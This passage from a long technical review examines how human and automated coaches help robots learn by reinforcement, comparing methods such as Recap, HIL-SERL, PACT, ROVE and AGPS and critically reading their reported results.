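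The value function now provides the foresight that the coach provided at the wall, because each label covers about a second of movement but reflects how the rest of the task is likely to go. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter at the wrong angle and later cannot insert it. A good value function should drop at the grasp, before the insertion fails. A coach who steps in only after the insertion fails is too late to correct the grasp.

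Finally, the policy learns to reproduce all the data, good and bad, together with the labels. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label. Suppose the records at the wall contain 90 stays and 10 departures, and the labels are imperfect, with 8 of the departures and 9 of the stays marked positive. A policy that imitated all the records without using the labels would leave 10% of the time. Given the positive label, the policy leaves 8 times in 17, or 47% of the time. If the robot practises with this policy and the new labels are just as accurate, a second round of training on the new records raises the rate to 88%.

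But if the records contain no departures, the label has nothing to select. Recap relies on randomness in the policy and on the coach for new behaviour, an approach to exploration that Amin and colleagues call relatively naive. A takeover at the wall would add departures to the records, which relabelling could not do.

Amin and colleagues compared Recap on T-shirts and shorts with two common alternatives that learn from the same practice data. One gives more weight to imitating good actions, and the other is based on policy gradients. Both had much lower throughput than Recap, measured in successful attempts per hour.

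### How Recap labels a correction

Recap marks every action in a takeover as positive, whatever advantage the value function would give it. If the coach steers the robot from S0 to S3, the policy learns all three moves as good. The short-sighted robot learned nothing from its coached trip, and Recap solves this problem by training the robot to copy the coach's steering. The value function labels only the robot's own actions, including those just before the takeover.

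The rule assumes that the coach's actions are good. If an operator hesitates for two seconds before finding the right grip, the policy learns the hesitation as good behaviour. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 conference version of *π*0.6* that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over can disrupt a movement. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and help exploration, and leave speed and fine detail to practice.

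### Recap's results and the coach's share in them

These are the time limits, the amounts of practice and the outcomes, compared with the same model after demonstrations only:

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 alone in each of two rounds | success above 90%, throughput up by about half |
| Diverse laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success below 90% |
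| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | throughput doubled in the second round after an initial dip, success about 90% for folding and labelling |

Amin and colleagues say the tasks last 5 to 15 minutes, although an attempt at espresso or a T-shirt counts only if it finishes within 3 minutes 20 seconds. These are still long tasks by the field's standards. To make an espresso, the robot has to fill the portafilter at the grinder, tamp the coffee, lock the portafilter into the machine, fetch a cup, wait for the shot and serve it. After training, the model made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break.

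Physical Intelligence also says in its summary that the success rate for espresso more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. If failures only halved and success ended above 90%, the robot must have succeeded about 80% of the time before it practised.

These results do not show how much the corrections contributed. In the conference version, Amin and colleagues tested removing the robot's own attempts and keeping only demonstrations and corrections, and throughput fell. But they ran this test on T-shirts and shorts, which had no corrections because the robot had become nearly as fast as its experts and was hard to correct. The test therefore shows the value of the robot's own attempts. They report no test that keeps those attempts and removes the corrections.

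In another experiment, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which it usually got this wrong. After two rounds of training it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came from autonomous practice alone, but the appendix of the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections alongside about 1,000 without. The experiment with T-shirts and shorts is better evidence that practice can work without a coach, since throughput rose by half with no corrections.

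The corrections probably mattered more for the espresso and box tasks, where the robot could get stuck at many different stages. Amin and colleagues say that whether corrections or practice help more depends on the task, and that they generally saw the best results with both.

### Takeovers as ordinary experience

HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, gives takeovers no special label. Its learner is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. The program stores the coach's actions and the robot's own in a replay memory, which it draws on repeatedly. The reward is again sparse.

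Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe the updates. For each stored step from s to s′, the program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates. The robot adopts the coach's way of doing something only if the estimates come to favour it, so a clumsy takeover does less direct harm than in Recap. The learner can also go on to find a better way than the coach's.

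With a discount factor γ of 0.98 and attempts of up to 400 steps, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, as little as 0.03% of the value of a success reaches the first step. A takeover helps by producing successes and by reaching them in fewer steps.

### Credit for an attempt that the coach rescued

Liu and colleagues object that HIL-SERL gives the robot credit for its own mistakes. If the robot drifts off course, the coach takes over, and the attempt succeeds, the update carries the value of that success back from the coach's actions to the robot's bad ones before them. With a reward of 1 at the goal, leaving the wall immediately is worth 0.92 and staying for a step first is worth 0.90, so an error of 0.02 in the estimates is enough to hide the difference.

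Their method, PACT, first tries to locate the mistake. A small model learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. If the estimate falls by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the stretch from that point until progress resumes or the coach steps in. Because the model learns progress from complete demonstrations, the first step of a detour counts as progress even though it leads away from the goal. Turning back at S1 would lower the estimate, but standing still at the wall would not, so this rule could miss the robot's original mistake.

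PACT then compares two actions at the moment of takeover, the coach's action and the one the robot would have taken:

penalty = max(0, Q(robot's action) − Q(coach's action))

If the program still rates the robot's action higher than the coach's, it subtracts this penalty from the learning targets in the marked stretch. The last step gets the full penalty and the first gets about 5% of it, because early actions are less likely to have caused the takeover. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the coach's action and away from the rejected one.

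On five tabletop tasks with a physical arm, the results were:

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Training time, HIL-SERL | Training time, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 23 min | 21 min |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 52 min | 30 min |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 75 min | 47 min |
| Put an eggplant on a plate | 55% | 70% | 111 min | 95 min |
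| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 143 min | 122 min |

To check their explanation, Liu and colleagues compared the value estimates in the marked stretches with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's were too low on all five, by 0.04 to 0.15, and were less accurate than HIL-SERL's on four of them. PACT therefore lowers the program's estimates for suspect actions without making them more accurate. That may be appropriate when a person has just had to step in, and Liu and colleagues describe the correction as directional rather than precise.

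In a separate test on block insertion, removing the penalty and the search for mistakes lowered success after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%. Removing the direct pull on the policy lowered it to 80%. So most of the gain seems to come from how the program assigns credit.

### Takeovers as preferences

A takeover can also show which of two actions the coach prefers. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store the coach's action together with the one that the robot proposed at that moment. Their learner trains on the task reward much as HIL-SERL does, but the policy also tries to reduce

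β(s) × (distance to the coach's action − distance to the rejected action)

The factor β(s) sets how much influence the coach has in each situation. Training pushes it towards 0 in situations where the coach hasn't taken over. Where the coach has, its target rises with the difference between the estimated value of the coach's action and that of the robot's current one. The coach's influence should therefore shrink as the robot's actions get closer to the coach's in estimated value.

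The target cannot shrink very far, though, because it is the logistic function of the difference in value between the two actions, which gives 0.5 when they are equally good. With a total reward of at most 1, the values should rarely differ by more than about 1, so the target should usually stay between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. In any situation where the coach once took over, training therefore still pulls the robot somewhat towards the coach's old action, even after the robot has found a better one.

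Mo and colleagues tested the method on a physical Franka arm, against HIL-SERL and several other ways of using takeovers. HG-DAgger only imitates the coach, while SILRI combines imitation with reinforcement learning. After training, the arms worked alone:

| Task | Average time with OHP-RL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 2.4 s | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
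| Push a ball | 6.3 s | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 7.8 s | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

Pushing the ball, which Mo and colleagues say requires long-horizon interaction, takes about six seconds. The time limit for Recap's box task is nearly a hundred times as long. Mo and colleagues also report that learning becomes harder as tasks get longer, so their results are weak evidence for tasks that last minutes.

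The sandbag task also directly tested the idea behind the method. Takeovers in the main experiment brought the arm close to a good path, while those in a variant only moved it out of danger. In the variant, SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A robot that copies such a takeover learns to retreat, but one that treats it as a preference learns mainly that its own action was worse. Preferences alone were not enough, though, as success on the bell fell to 34% without reinforcement learning from the task reward.

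### Takeovers of mixed quality

Taking over a humanoid robot is much harder than taking over a pair of arms on a table. In *ROVE* (2026), a project led by XPENG Robotics, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot's whole body and both hands through motion capture. The operator first has to match the robot's posture, gets little touch feedback, and often begins by hesitating or pulling a hand back. *ROVE* therefore disputes an assumption it attributes to Recap and HIL-SERL, that the coach's actions are the best available.

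ROVE divides a coached attempt into the robot's own part, an adaptation stage in which the operator gets used to the situation, and a recovery. As in Recap, each step carries a penalty of 1 and the program does not discount later rewards. But when the adaptation stage ends, the program applies a penalty of 500, as it does for a failed attempt. Everything before that moment, including the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, therefore gets a low value even if the attempt ends well, while the recovery keeps its high value.

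ROVE also makes the value function deliberately optimistic. An average over good and bad attempts would undervalue a situation from which a good recovery is possible, so ROVE gives more weight to the better outcomes. Suppose half the attempts from some situation end with a return of −10 and half with −510, for an average of −260. If the program weights errors nine times as heavily when the actual return is above the estimate as when it is below, the estimate rises to −60. This weighting can also overvalue a risky move that happened to succeed. The value function learns from further examples of recovery in videos of people doing the same tasks.

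Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, a humanoid robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which imitates the takeovers directly, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often hesitated when using it.

ROVE also had a higher average success rate than Recap. The paper attributes the gap to both better value estimates and different labels for the coach's actions, so the comparison does not show how much Recap's always-positive labels hurt its performance. Those labels may do little harm when an expert guides two arms with simple grippers, which is the setting Amin and colleagues chose them for.

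OHP-RL, PACT and ROVE each did best in tests by their own developers, on different robots and tasks, so these comparisons don't establish one best use of takeovers. Their results do agree that a method loses information about what the robot was doing wrong if it treats the coach's actions as simply correct, or as no different from the robot's own.

### The cost of human attention

All these methods use a lot of human time. If every coached attempt in the Recap experiments had run to its time limit, the espresso task would have needed about 24 hours of expert supervision and the box task 60 hours in each round. People also had to judge the outcome of every attempt and reset the scene. ROVE needs a motion-capture operator and a supervisor who watches for failures.

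Training on short tasks takes much less time, and Res-HIL needed only 45 minutes for its cable task. But the coach may be steering for much of that time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a person controlled the arm for an average of 47% of steps with HIL-SERL and 32% with PACT. If the arm moved throughout training, the person steered for about 40 minutes per task with HIL-SERL and 24 with PACT. Watching time fell by a smaller proportion, from 81 minutes to 63, because a coach has to watch even when the robot needs no help.

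Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, see human supervision as a barrier to training many robots at once, because each robot needs its own supervisor, supervisors get tired, and some are better than others. They also suspect that people teach too narrow a path. After training with HIL-SERL, the robot's learned values were high only in a thin corridor along the direct route its coaches had shown it, and in one test the robot froze when it started to one side.

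### Automating the coach

Chen and colleagues' system, AGPS, replaces the coach with a program built around a vision-language model. The model is too slow to supervise every movement, so a detector compares the current attempt with expert demonstrations. If the attempt is less like the demonstrations than 95% of them are like one another, the detector pauses the robot and calls the model.

The model finds the important points in the camera image, such as a plug and its socket, and other software converts them into positions in space. The program can then steer the arm through a few corrective waypoints, much as a person would in a takeover. It can also draw a box around the part of the workspace that matters and block any action that would take the arm outside it. The box prevents a lot of pointless exploration, but it has to be large enough. A box drawn tightly around the robot and its goal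 would rule out the detour around the wall.

With AGPS, a physical robot arm learned to insert a USB plug in 8 minutes, faster than with HIL-SERL. It learned to hang a decorative knot on a hook in 50 minutes, while the robot with a human coach had no successes before minute 42. AGPS also did better at folding a towel. Each success rate comes from ten attempts, so the times are approximate. Chen and colleagues credit the USB result to the box the program drew. A person could draw such a box too, so the comparison does not show that the program gives better corrections than people do.

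The program coached the tasks much better than it performed them. Working alone, it hung the knot in 90% of attempts and folded the towel in 70%, but it never inserted the plug because it could not locate the socket to within a millimetre. The robot learned the remaining precision from the task reward. A coach can evidently be useful without being able to do the whole task, as long as the robot can tell from the reward when it has succeeded.

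With AGPS, a robot can practise without a person supervising it, but people are still needed for the preparation. The method requires human demonstrations, which the detector also uses as its standard of normal behaviour, and a classifier trained to recognise success.

UniIntervene, another attempt to automate the coach, reportedly reduced human interventions by 57% and raised success by 8.6%. How much labour this saves depends on whether someone still has to watch the robot between interventions.

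## What coaching changes in the robot's behaviour

A coach can affect which actions the robot tries during training, how fast it learns, which policy it ends with, and what it still does after the coach has left. These effects can occur separately. A takeover can get a short-sighted robot round the wall once without changing what it does next time, while a coach who guides a far-sighted robot may only save it time. Each effect therefore needs its own comparison:

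| Effect | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|
| Actions tried in training | Records of coached and uncoached practice from the same starting points |
| Speed of learning | Practice steps and human hours needed to reach a fixed score |
| Final policy | Scores after both robots have stopped improving |
| What survives | Scores without the coach, immediately and after further learning |

A success rate measured while the coach is helping reflects the coach's skill as well as the robot's.

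### Coaching a robotic sonographer

An ultrasound probe gives a clear picture only if it is in the right place, at the right angle and under the right pressure. Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues (2024), in *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer*, taught a physical robot arm to find such pictures on a phantom, an artificial bladder. A neural network rated each image from 1 to 5, or 0 if the probe was pressing too lightly. With q as the rating, the built-in reward was

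r = 10 + q/5 for the top rating, and q/5 otherwise.

A perfect image earned a reward of 11, and the next best earned 0.8. Few combinations of position, angle and force give a good image, and the uncoached robot spent much of its time on combinations that gave poor ones.

In the coached runs, an expert regularly paused the robot and pushed the arm by hand until the image was rated at least 4. The program then bent the robot's planned path smoothly towards the correction, added a small reward for the states along the new path, and pulled the policy towards the actions that follow that path. It also penalised abrupt changes in position or force.

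Raina and colleagues trained one policy without coaching and three with coaching at different intervals, for up to 200,000 steps, or about eight hours. They then ran each policy ten times, for up to 50 steps, on the original phantom and on a version with an added layer of gel. In each pair of figures below, the original phantom comes first:

| Coaching | Steps until learning converged | High-quality images per trial | Step of the first one |
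|---|---|---|---|
| None | not within 200,000 | 2.1 and 1.5 | 45 and 47 |
| Every 20,000 steps | about 150,000 | 8.2 and 5.9 | 35 and 38 |
| Every 10,000 steps | about 120,000 | 15.3 and 12.3 | 20 and 25 |
| Every 5,000 steps | 100,000 | 21.5 and 16.2 | 10 and 12 |

The paper reports that coaching increased the number of high-quality images by 74.5%, but that figure is the gain divided by the coached score rather than the uncoached one. Even the least frequent coaching produced about four times as many high-quality images as no coaching, and the most frequent produced about ten times as many. The expert did not have to step in often, since coaching every 5,000 steps means only about 20 interventions in 100,000.

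Coaching seems to help mostly by getting the robot to the right place sooner. Assuming every trial ran for 50 steps, the uncoached robot had only about six steps left on the original phantom after finding a good image, and about 35% of its images from then on were good. For the three coached robots, about half of the images after that point were good, regardless of how often the expert had stepped in. More frequent coaching therefore shortened the search but did little to help the robot hold a good view.

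The study is good evidence that coaching speeds up learning. However, its 25% figure comes from comparing the coached robot with one that had not converged when training stopped, so the uncoached robot might eventually have done as well. The coached robots also had a different reward, which included the penalty for abrupt movement, and Raina and colleagues did not test that reward without the expert's corrections. With only one policy per setting, chance may also have affected the results.

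The coached policies worked without the expert in the tests. They would probably also persist through further practice, because the built-in reward favours the behaviour the coach taught. Once a robot has learned where to find an image worth 11, that reward reinforces going there.

### Adapting a skill to a new goal

In an earlier project, some of the same researchers used a coach to change what the robot was trying to achieve. In *Extending Policy from One-Shot Learning through Coaching*, Balakuntala, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) showed a robot one filmed demonstration of a person scooping steel ball bearings from one container and tipping them into another. The program broke the demonstration into skills the robot already had, and the robot practised alone to find the scooping movement that met the least resistance.

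The coach then asked the robot to pour a particular weight of ball bearings, which the demonstration had not taught it to do. The coach entered the weight and told the robot which movement to adjust and in which direction, here tilting the scoop down. The robot tried different tilts, used a force sensor to estimate how much it had poured, and received a reward based on the result. For a target of 100 grams, learning converged within 30 trials.

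The coach's hint reduced the search from six possible directions of movement to one, so it mainly affected which actions the robot tried. The coach did not judge any of the pours. Balakuntala and colleagues did not run the search without the hint, so the number of trials it saved is unknown. The robot needed no foresight, because each pour was a complete task with an immediate result.

### Faster learning or a better policy

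Faster learning does not always lead to a better final policy. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) trained simulated agents to follow advice and then to act without it. The tasks included moving a point or a four-legged "ant" through a maze and handling objects in a grid of rooms.

An agent first learns to follow simple advice, such as which direction to move at each step. The program adds the advice to the agent's observations and rewards the agent for following it. Learning to follow advice is much easier than learning the whole task, because the agent doesn't have to discover the route.

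The agent then learns to follow richer advice, such as a waypoint several moves away. A coach guides it through tasks with the simple advice while the program records the waypoint that would have applied at each moment. From these records, the agent learns which action to take for each waypoint. Finally, the coach uses the richer advice to guide the agent through a new task, and a second policy learns to reproduce the agent's actions from the situation and the task alone, so it can work without the coach's advice.

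These are the success rates without advice at the same point in training, with scripted coaches. The waypoints gave positions relative to the agent:

| Maze | Coached with waypoints | Coached with directions | Trained on demonstrations | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 6 × 6 | 99% | 90% | 87% | 27% |
| Point, 10 × 10 | 85% | 69% | 64% | 11% |
| Point, 13 × 13 | 45% | 16% | 28% | 8% |
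| Ant, 3 × 3 | 80% | 25% | not tested | 0% |
| Ant, 6 × 6 | 55% | 4% | not tested | 0% |
| Ant, 7 × 10 | 0% | 0% | not tested | 0% |

With much more training, reinforcement learning alone became nearly perfect in the two smaller ant mazes, while the coached agents levelled off. Coaching therefore produced the worse policy in the long run, although the table, which shows an earlier point in training, makes coaching look like the only way to learn these mazes. Watkins and colleagues attribute such limits to agents misinterpreting some of the advice, because the final policy then learns from the agents' mistakes. TAMER had shown the same pattern in Tetris, learning quickly at first but levelling off at a low level of performance.

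Watkins and colleagues counted each piece of advice and each reward as one unit of supervision. In the point mazes, the best form of advice needed less than a twentieth of the supervision that reinforcement learning did, including the supervision used to teach the agent to follow advice. The savings made up for that initial teaching only after about four new mazes. This count assumes that a waypoint and a single reward take the coach equal work, which Watkins and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

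Watkins and colleagues also tried human coaches, all Berkeley researchers, who clicked waypoints on a screen for half an hour. The resulting policies worked without advice, but the team calls the results suggestive because it did only two runs for the ant and three for the grid of rooms.

### When the coach falls silent

A robot's behaviour can still change after its coach gradually stops giving feedback, even if the coach is satisfied with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* examined this period in 2019 with an agent in the video game Minecraft. The agent saw only images of a room and could move forward, turn left or turn right. Its two tasks were to reach a gold block and to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. It learned from human feedback alone, so the experiments compared two ways of using a coach, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER (a neural-network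 version of TAMER).

Two of the researchers did the coaching. With Deep COACH, they taught each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 signals. In the gold-block task, most of their early feedback was negative, unlike the feedback from Sophie's teachers, and they gave less feedback as the agent improved. By the end of the patrol task, they had almost stopped giving any. This fits the theory that people judge an action against the agent's current habits. But feedback for Deep TAMER also declined in the gold-block task, and feedback would also decline if the coaches had nothing left to correct.

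Deep TAMER had trouble with left and right turns. It gives equal credit to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 2 seconds before a signal. If the agent turned left and then right in that time, both turns get the same credit, and the next signal can cover some of the same actions again. The agent sometimes turned back and forth. Deep COACH gives most of the credit to one action and only 35% as much to the action before it, so it is less likely to mix up the two turns.

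Deep COACH also stores past feedback and keeps learning from random samples of it when the coach gives none. An unlucky sample occasionally made the agent forget part of the patrol and cut across the room. The agent almost always recovered after a few more updates, but in some Deep TAMER trials the forgetting was permanent. A robot that keeps learning from old feedback can get worse even if the coach makes no new mistakes.

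Deep COACH deliberately keeps the probabilities of the three actions close together, so that a few feedback signals are enough to change which one the agent is most likely to take. The original COACH could get stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback. However, close probabilities may also make it easier for a stray update to disrupt good behaviour. The experiment ran only three patrol trials for each method, too few to show how often this happens.

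### What remains without the coach

Recent studies test more directly what a robot can do alone after coaching. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated kitchens, with a vision-language model as the coach. The robot policy could carry out single steps, such as opening a cabinet, but it often stalled partway through longer tasks and then almost never continued unaided.

At regular intervals, the coach replaced the overall instruction with the next unfinished step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." Tao and colleagues tested this by restarting two robot policies from 500 stalled states and changing only the instruction. Always naming the correct next step raised the share of attempts that completed that step from about 3% to about 13%, but most attempts still failed. Rewording the original instruction made no clear difference, and naming the wrong step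 made the robot less likely to finish the task, so the content of the advice mattered.

Tao and colleagues then trained one of the policies on its successful coached attempts, with the coach's words replaced by the original instruction. They compared it with policies trained on the same amount of other data, and tested them all on the same 18 tasks in new kitchens:

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
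| Before coaching | 47.4% |
| Before coaching, with the coach present during the test | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations, tested alone | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own uncoached successes, tested alone | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes, tested alone | 59.3% |

The robot did better after the coach left than with the coach present. The coach rescued 28.7% of the attempts the robot would have failed alone, but also redirected the robot when it was already doing well. The results imply that the coach spoiled more than 40% of the attempts the robot would have completed alone. The robot trained only on successful attempts, so it learned from the rescues and not from the failures.

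Coaching also changed what the robot experienced during practice. A third of its coached successes came from starting points where it had failed alone, and it tended to improve most on the tasks with the most such successes. But when Tao and colleagues kept the coach's words in the training data, the robot succeeded only 51.7% of the time without the coach, about the same as after uncoached practice. To act alone, it had to learn to connect the coached actions with the original instruction. Watkins and colleagues had removed the advice from their final policy's input for the same reason.

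The coach in the best version received a text description of the objects and the robot. A coach that saw only the camera images still raised success to 56.8%. The experiment shows that good step-by-step advice can have a lasting effect, but both coaches were programs, and human coaches might not give equally good advice.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a physical robot that people coached to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. When asked to do the whole task, the robot completed part of it after a few false starts. It did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions. Physical Intelligence then used the instructions from several coached attempts to train a second model that generates the robot's next instruction, and the robot performed the task without a human coach. Across five kitchen tasks, the second model's instructions worked roughly as well as live coaching.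 The model that moves the arms did not have to change, so the robot learned the coach's sequence of instructions rather than any new physical skill.

If a robot needs less help over time, that is another sign that coaching has had an effect. In *Recova* (2026), a person took over in seven of eight attempts at drawing a mahjong tile in the first round of training, and in none of seven in the fourth. Between rounds, the policy learned to imitate people's corrections. The robot completed six of those last seven attempts by itself, so it did need less help. Across all tasks, average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5%. Like the results for Recap, these figures compare performance before and after training, so they do not separate the effect of the corrections from that of more data.

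No robot in these studies went on learning for a long time from a built-in reward that disagreed with the coach. That kind of learning undoes the coaching at the wall.

### Planning or a familiar route

A robot that leaves the wall may have learned where the detour leads, or it may only have learned to leave whenever it is at S0. It makes the same trip in both cases, so repeating the trip cannot show which it has learned. A test has to change the task so that the old habit is no longer best, then observe what the robot does before anyone gives it new feedback.

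Suppose someone opens a door in the wall, and going through it immediately earns the reward of 10 for reaching the goal. A robot with γ = 0 that learned from praise predicts positive feedback for starting the detour and 0 for the untried door, so it keeps taking the detour. A robot that plans with γ = 0.9 and knows where the door leads values the door at 10 and the detour at 6.2, so it goes through the door.

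The far-sighted frogs found a way round a blocked route, which is some evidence of planning. But they had a map of the maze, and most coached robot arms have no comparable map.

More recent studies mostly change the surroundings but not the steps of the task. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) used people's interventions to improve a physical robot's policy. The robot's success rate rose from 65% to 85% in the familiar setting, and from 25% to 55%, 10% to 30%, and 25% to 55% in three altered settings. A robot that only imitated the corrections did not improve in any setting, and in one its success rate fell from 25% to 10%. A robot can evidently apply what it learns from a coach to unfamiliar scenes, depending on how its program uses the corrections. But a robot with flexible reactions could do this without planning.

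The kitchen results have the same limitation. Tao and colleagues trained only the part of their policy that predicts upcoming video frames, and did not change the part that turns predictions into movements. They conclude that the robot learned what should happen next. This is a form of foresight, but the robot may have learned it separately for each of the 18 tasks.

A harder test would remove something the usual sequence depends on. In one kitchen task, the robot puts a croissant in a pan and turns on the stove. If someone hid the pan in a cabinet, the robot would first have to open the cabinet and fetch the pan. It has the skills to do this, but no coach has told it to use them there. The robot faced a similar challenge in the uncoached air fryer attempt, where it had to combine familiar skills for a new task and did not finish.

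## Simulation and physical robots compared

In many coaching experiments, a program replaces the robot, the coach or both. Each substitution can distort the results differently. A simulated robot moves the instant it receives a command, and its exact position is always available. A simulated coach has no lapses of attention and makes no keying errors unless a researcher programs them in. If a method works with a simulated robot and coach but works less well with a physical robot and a human coach, either change could be the reason.

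To separate the effect of the coach from the effect of the robot, researchers would have to run the same task under four conditions, testing a programmed coach and a human coach on both a simulated robot and a physical one. No study seems to have done this. Most physical trials are demonstrations at the end of a paper, with a single coach and no score to compare with the simulated results.

### Nexi, taught by praise and blame alone

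In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER to train Nexi, a physical robot on a wheeled base. At each step Nexi turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still, depending on the distance and direction of a movable object on the floor. Knox did all the training. He held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1, and taught five behaviours:

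| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | Active training (min) | Whole session (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Approach the object and stop right in front of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
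| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind it, as if repelled | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The program was the same each time, and only Knox's feedback and his handling of the object changed. The training times do not show which behaviours were harder to teach, because Knox taught "go to" first. By the time he taught the other four, he had another half day of practice, a better teaching strategy and a fix for a sensing problem.

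Most of the failed sessions had occurred because the cameras lost track of the object. Nexi located the object with motion-capture cameras, and when it left their range, the program kept using its last known position. Knox could still see the object, so he went on judging the robot's response to a situation that the program had not recorded. He and his colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and he then taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions. The other main source of confusion was a delay between a new command and the visible movement. Knox and colleagues note that simulations are generally free of such problems.

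For all five behaviours, the right move depends only on where the object is now, and a good move usually looks good at once. The study shows that one person can teach a physical robot several behaviours by feedback alone, but it doesn't test whether the coach can supply foresight.

### The TurtleBot and the lure

MacGlashan and colleagues came closer to testing this when they tried their COACH algorithm on a TurtleBot. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose an action based on camera images, which its program reduced to rough measures of where a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder appeared. The coach, one of the researchers, used a game controller and could not see these measures.

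Three of the five behaviours were simple reactions to the ball. The robot learned to follow it, to approach it when far away and back off when close, and to back away when close and turn away when far. In the fourth, the robot travelled back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The coach taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was near, then taught it the same for the cylinder. Putting both objects in the room combined the two responses.

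For the fifth, driving to the cylinder, the coach used lure training, a method from animal training. The animal first learns to follow an object, and the trainer then uses that object to lead it through something harder. The coach taught the TurtleBot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and rewarded the whole trip with the +4 button. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

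A coach could also use a ball as a lure at the wall. The robot would follow it round the detour before learning any reason to go that way, much as in a takeover, but nobody would have to steer. The reward on arrival would then have to link the robot's movements to something it will see again when the ball is gone. The TurtleBot had the cylinder for this, but a robot facing a bare wall would need another landmark.

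Each behaviour took less than two minutes, or at most about 3,600 decisions, to teach and check. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours on the same robot but failed at the other two. It forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and it has no way to reward a long series of past actions. These results are one coach's observations, without scores. The algorithm's simulated tests used a different task and programmed feedback, so they can't show what difference the physical robot made.

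### One road, simulated and physical

D-COACH is a separate method, despite its name. It builds on COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, which shares only its acronym with the TurtleBot's algorithm. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, designed it for actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. The coach indicates only the direction of the correction, for instance "more to the left". If the robot took action a, the program trains the policy towards

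a + h · e

where h is 1 for more, −1 for less and 0 for no correction, and e is a fixed step size. The program also stores these corrected actions and trains on them repeatedly.

A human teacher used D-COACH to train a physical Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive on a model road. Each attempt lasted up to 30 seconds and ended early if the robot left the permitted area. The robot learned to drive both when it could use the whole road and when it had to keep to the right lane, though it was slower in the second case.

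The following year, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, used the same road for a simulated Duckiebot and a physical one. Ten people each coached the simulated robot for up to 20 minutes with an improved version of D-COACH and with the original. An experienced teacher then taught the physical robot to drive well in six minutes. These results don't show which robot was easier to teach, because the coaches differed in experience and the paper gives no driving score for the physical robot. The team also taught a small physical arm to push an object and to follow one, each within 20 minutes, but made no comparison there either.

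Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, come closer to a matched test. They used a physical Nao, a small humanoid robot, and a simulation with the same dimensions and joints. The robot's left elbow had to follow a repeating movement. A person wore an armband that read muscle signals, which formed part of the robot's input, and rewarded or punished the robot by pressing keys. The study compared this human reward with reward from a program and with a combination of the two. Mathewson and Pilarski conclude only that human feedback may help, and call the work a preliminary report. The task required little foresight, because it involved one joint and the error was visible at every moment.

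### Training in simulation, then walking outside it

A coach can also do all the teaching in simulation. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trained a navigation policy this way for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot had to reach a goal 5 to 15 metres away, with a sparse reward of 10 for arriving, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

The coach looks at a situation and an action and says whether the direction is right, should turn clockwise, or should turn anticlockwise. A neural network learns to predict these answers. During every second practice attempt, the program uses the network's predictions to adjust the robot's chosen direction, possibly several times, before the robot moves. The policy then learns from the resulting experience using the built-in reward, with γ at 0.995. The guidance eventually stops.

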